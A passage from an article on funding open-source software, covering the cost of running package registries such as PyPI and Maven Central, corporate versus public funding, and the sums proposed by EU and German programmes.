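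Much of the use that coding agents create will fall outside these rules. The hair salon's booking website, for example, is generally not a product under the Act. OSI also asked the Commission to favour companies in government technology purchasing if they support the software they depend on, and to encourage tax relief for open-source contributions. The June strategy included neither measure, though either could have moved money to maintainers more directly.

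### The cost of running registries

Package registries complain instead that serving downloads has become expensive. In September 2025, the organisations behind PyPI, Maven Central, crates.io and several other registries said in a joint statement that companies' automated systems download packages on an enormous scale, while a few donors and sponsors cover most of the cost. AI agents add to the traffic each time they set up a new environment.

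Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reported in 2024 that 1% of internet addresses used 83% of the registry's bandwidth. If a registry with the same pattern of use cost $5 million a year to run and billed that 1% for their share, it would recover $4.15 million. The other 99%, which would include most hobbyists and small companies, could keep downloading for free.

Registries have so far been cautious about imposing limits and fees. Sonatype has limited how fast the heaviest users can download, and PyPI charges companies for accounts for managing the packages they publish. No major registry seems to charge the public for downloading ordinary open-source packages.

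A company that had to pay for downloads would probably keep its own copies, as the team with 80 downloads a day could have done. The registry's costs would then fall, even if it earned nothing. The fee covers servers and registry staff, so it would not help the packages' maintainers directly, but they would benefit if the registry spent its savings on stopping attacks such as Shai-Hulud.

### Public money or company money?

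Open-source code is a good example of what economists call a public good, because it is hard to keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Other companies therefore have the same reason as AI companies to let somebody else pay. A government can avoid this problem by funding the work from taxes, which companies also pay.

Governments are not always good at deciding what to fund, though. Applying takes time and some experience of writing proposals, and an overworked volunteer may have neither. Attention also tends to follow a crisis. On 14 October 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) appealed for sponsors and warned that everyone faced a growing risk without them. Hardly anyone outside the PHP community took notice until the emergency release a week later. Two days after that release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published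 its own appeal, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026).

Companies pledge money in response to crises. After a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java library, alarmed them in late 2021, the Open Source Security Foundation drew up a two-year plan that would cost about $150 million. Several large companies pledged a fifth of that, $30 million, when the plan launched in May 2022. The PHP Foundation's board members are still unpaid volunteers, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

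Corporate support is much larger than public funding, at an estimated $7.7 billion a year, most of it employees' time. A company's engineers know the software they use and can start work without applying for a grant. But they fix what their employer needs, and move to something else if its priorities change. A forgotten dependency is also unlikely to attract sponsors the way Tailwind did.

Recent annual averages for the German fund, Next Generation Internet, GitHub Sponsors, the March gift to Alpha-Omega and its sister foundation, and Anthropic's gift to Python add up to roughly $65 million, less than 1% of what organisations already contribute to open source. Even the Commission's €286 million a year would be about 4%. If companies cut the time their employees spend on open source by 5%, the loss would cancel out the entire European plan.

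Small sums can still make a big difference if they go to projects that companies don't fund. Paying one engineer for each of 1,000 neglected components would cost €100 million a year, which is twice the budget of the proposed EU fund but only a little over 1% of the corporate total. Funders would need a good list of those components and a commitment to keep paying after public attention fades.

For a project that used to sell something through its documentation, the amount of funding is less of an obstacle than its purpose. The template seller described earlier lost $70,000 a year, less than a fifth of the German fund's average investment in one technology. But a public funder would have to decide that the free framework was important infrastructure, and would pay for work on the framework, not for templates. When the contract ended, the project would again fall below the 84% of usage-independent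 income that Koren and colleagues' model requires.
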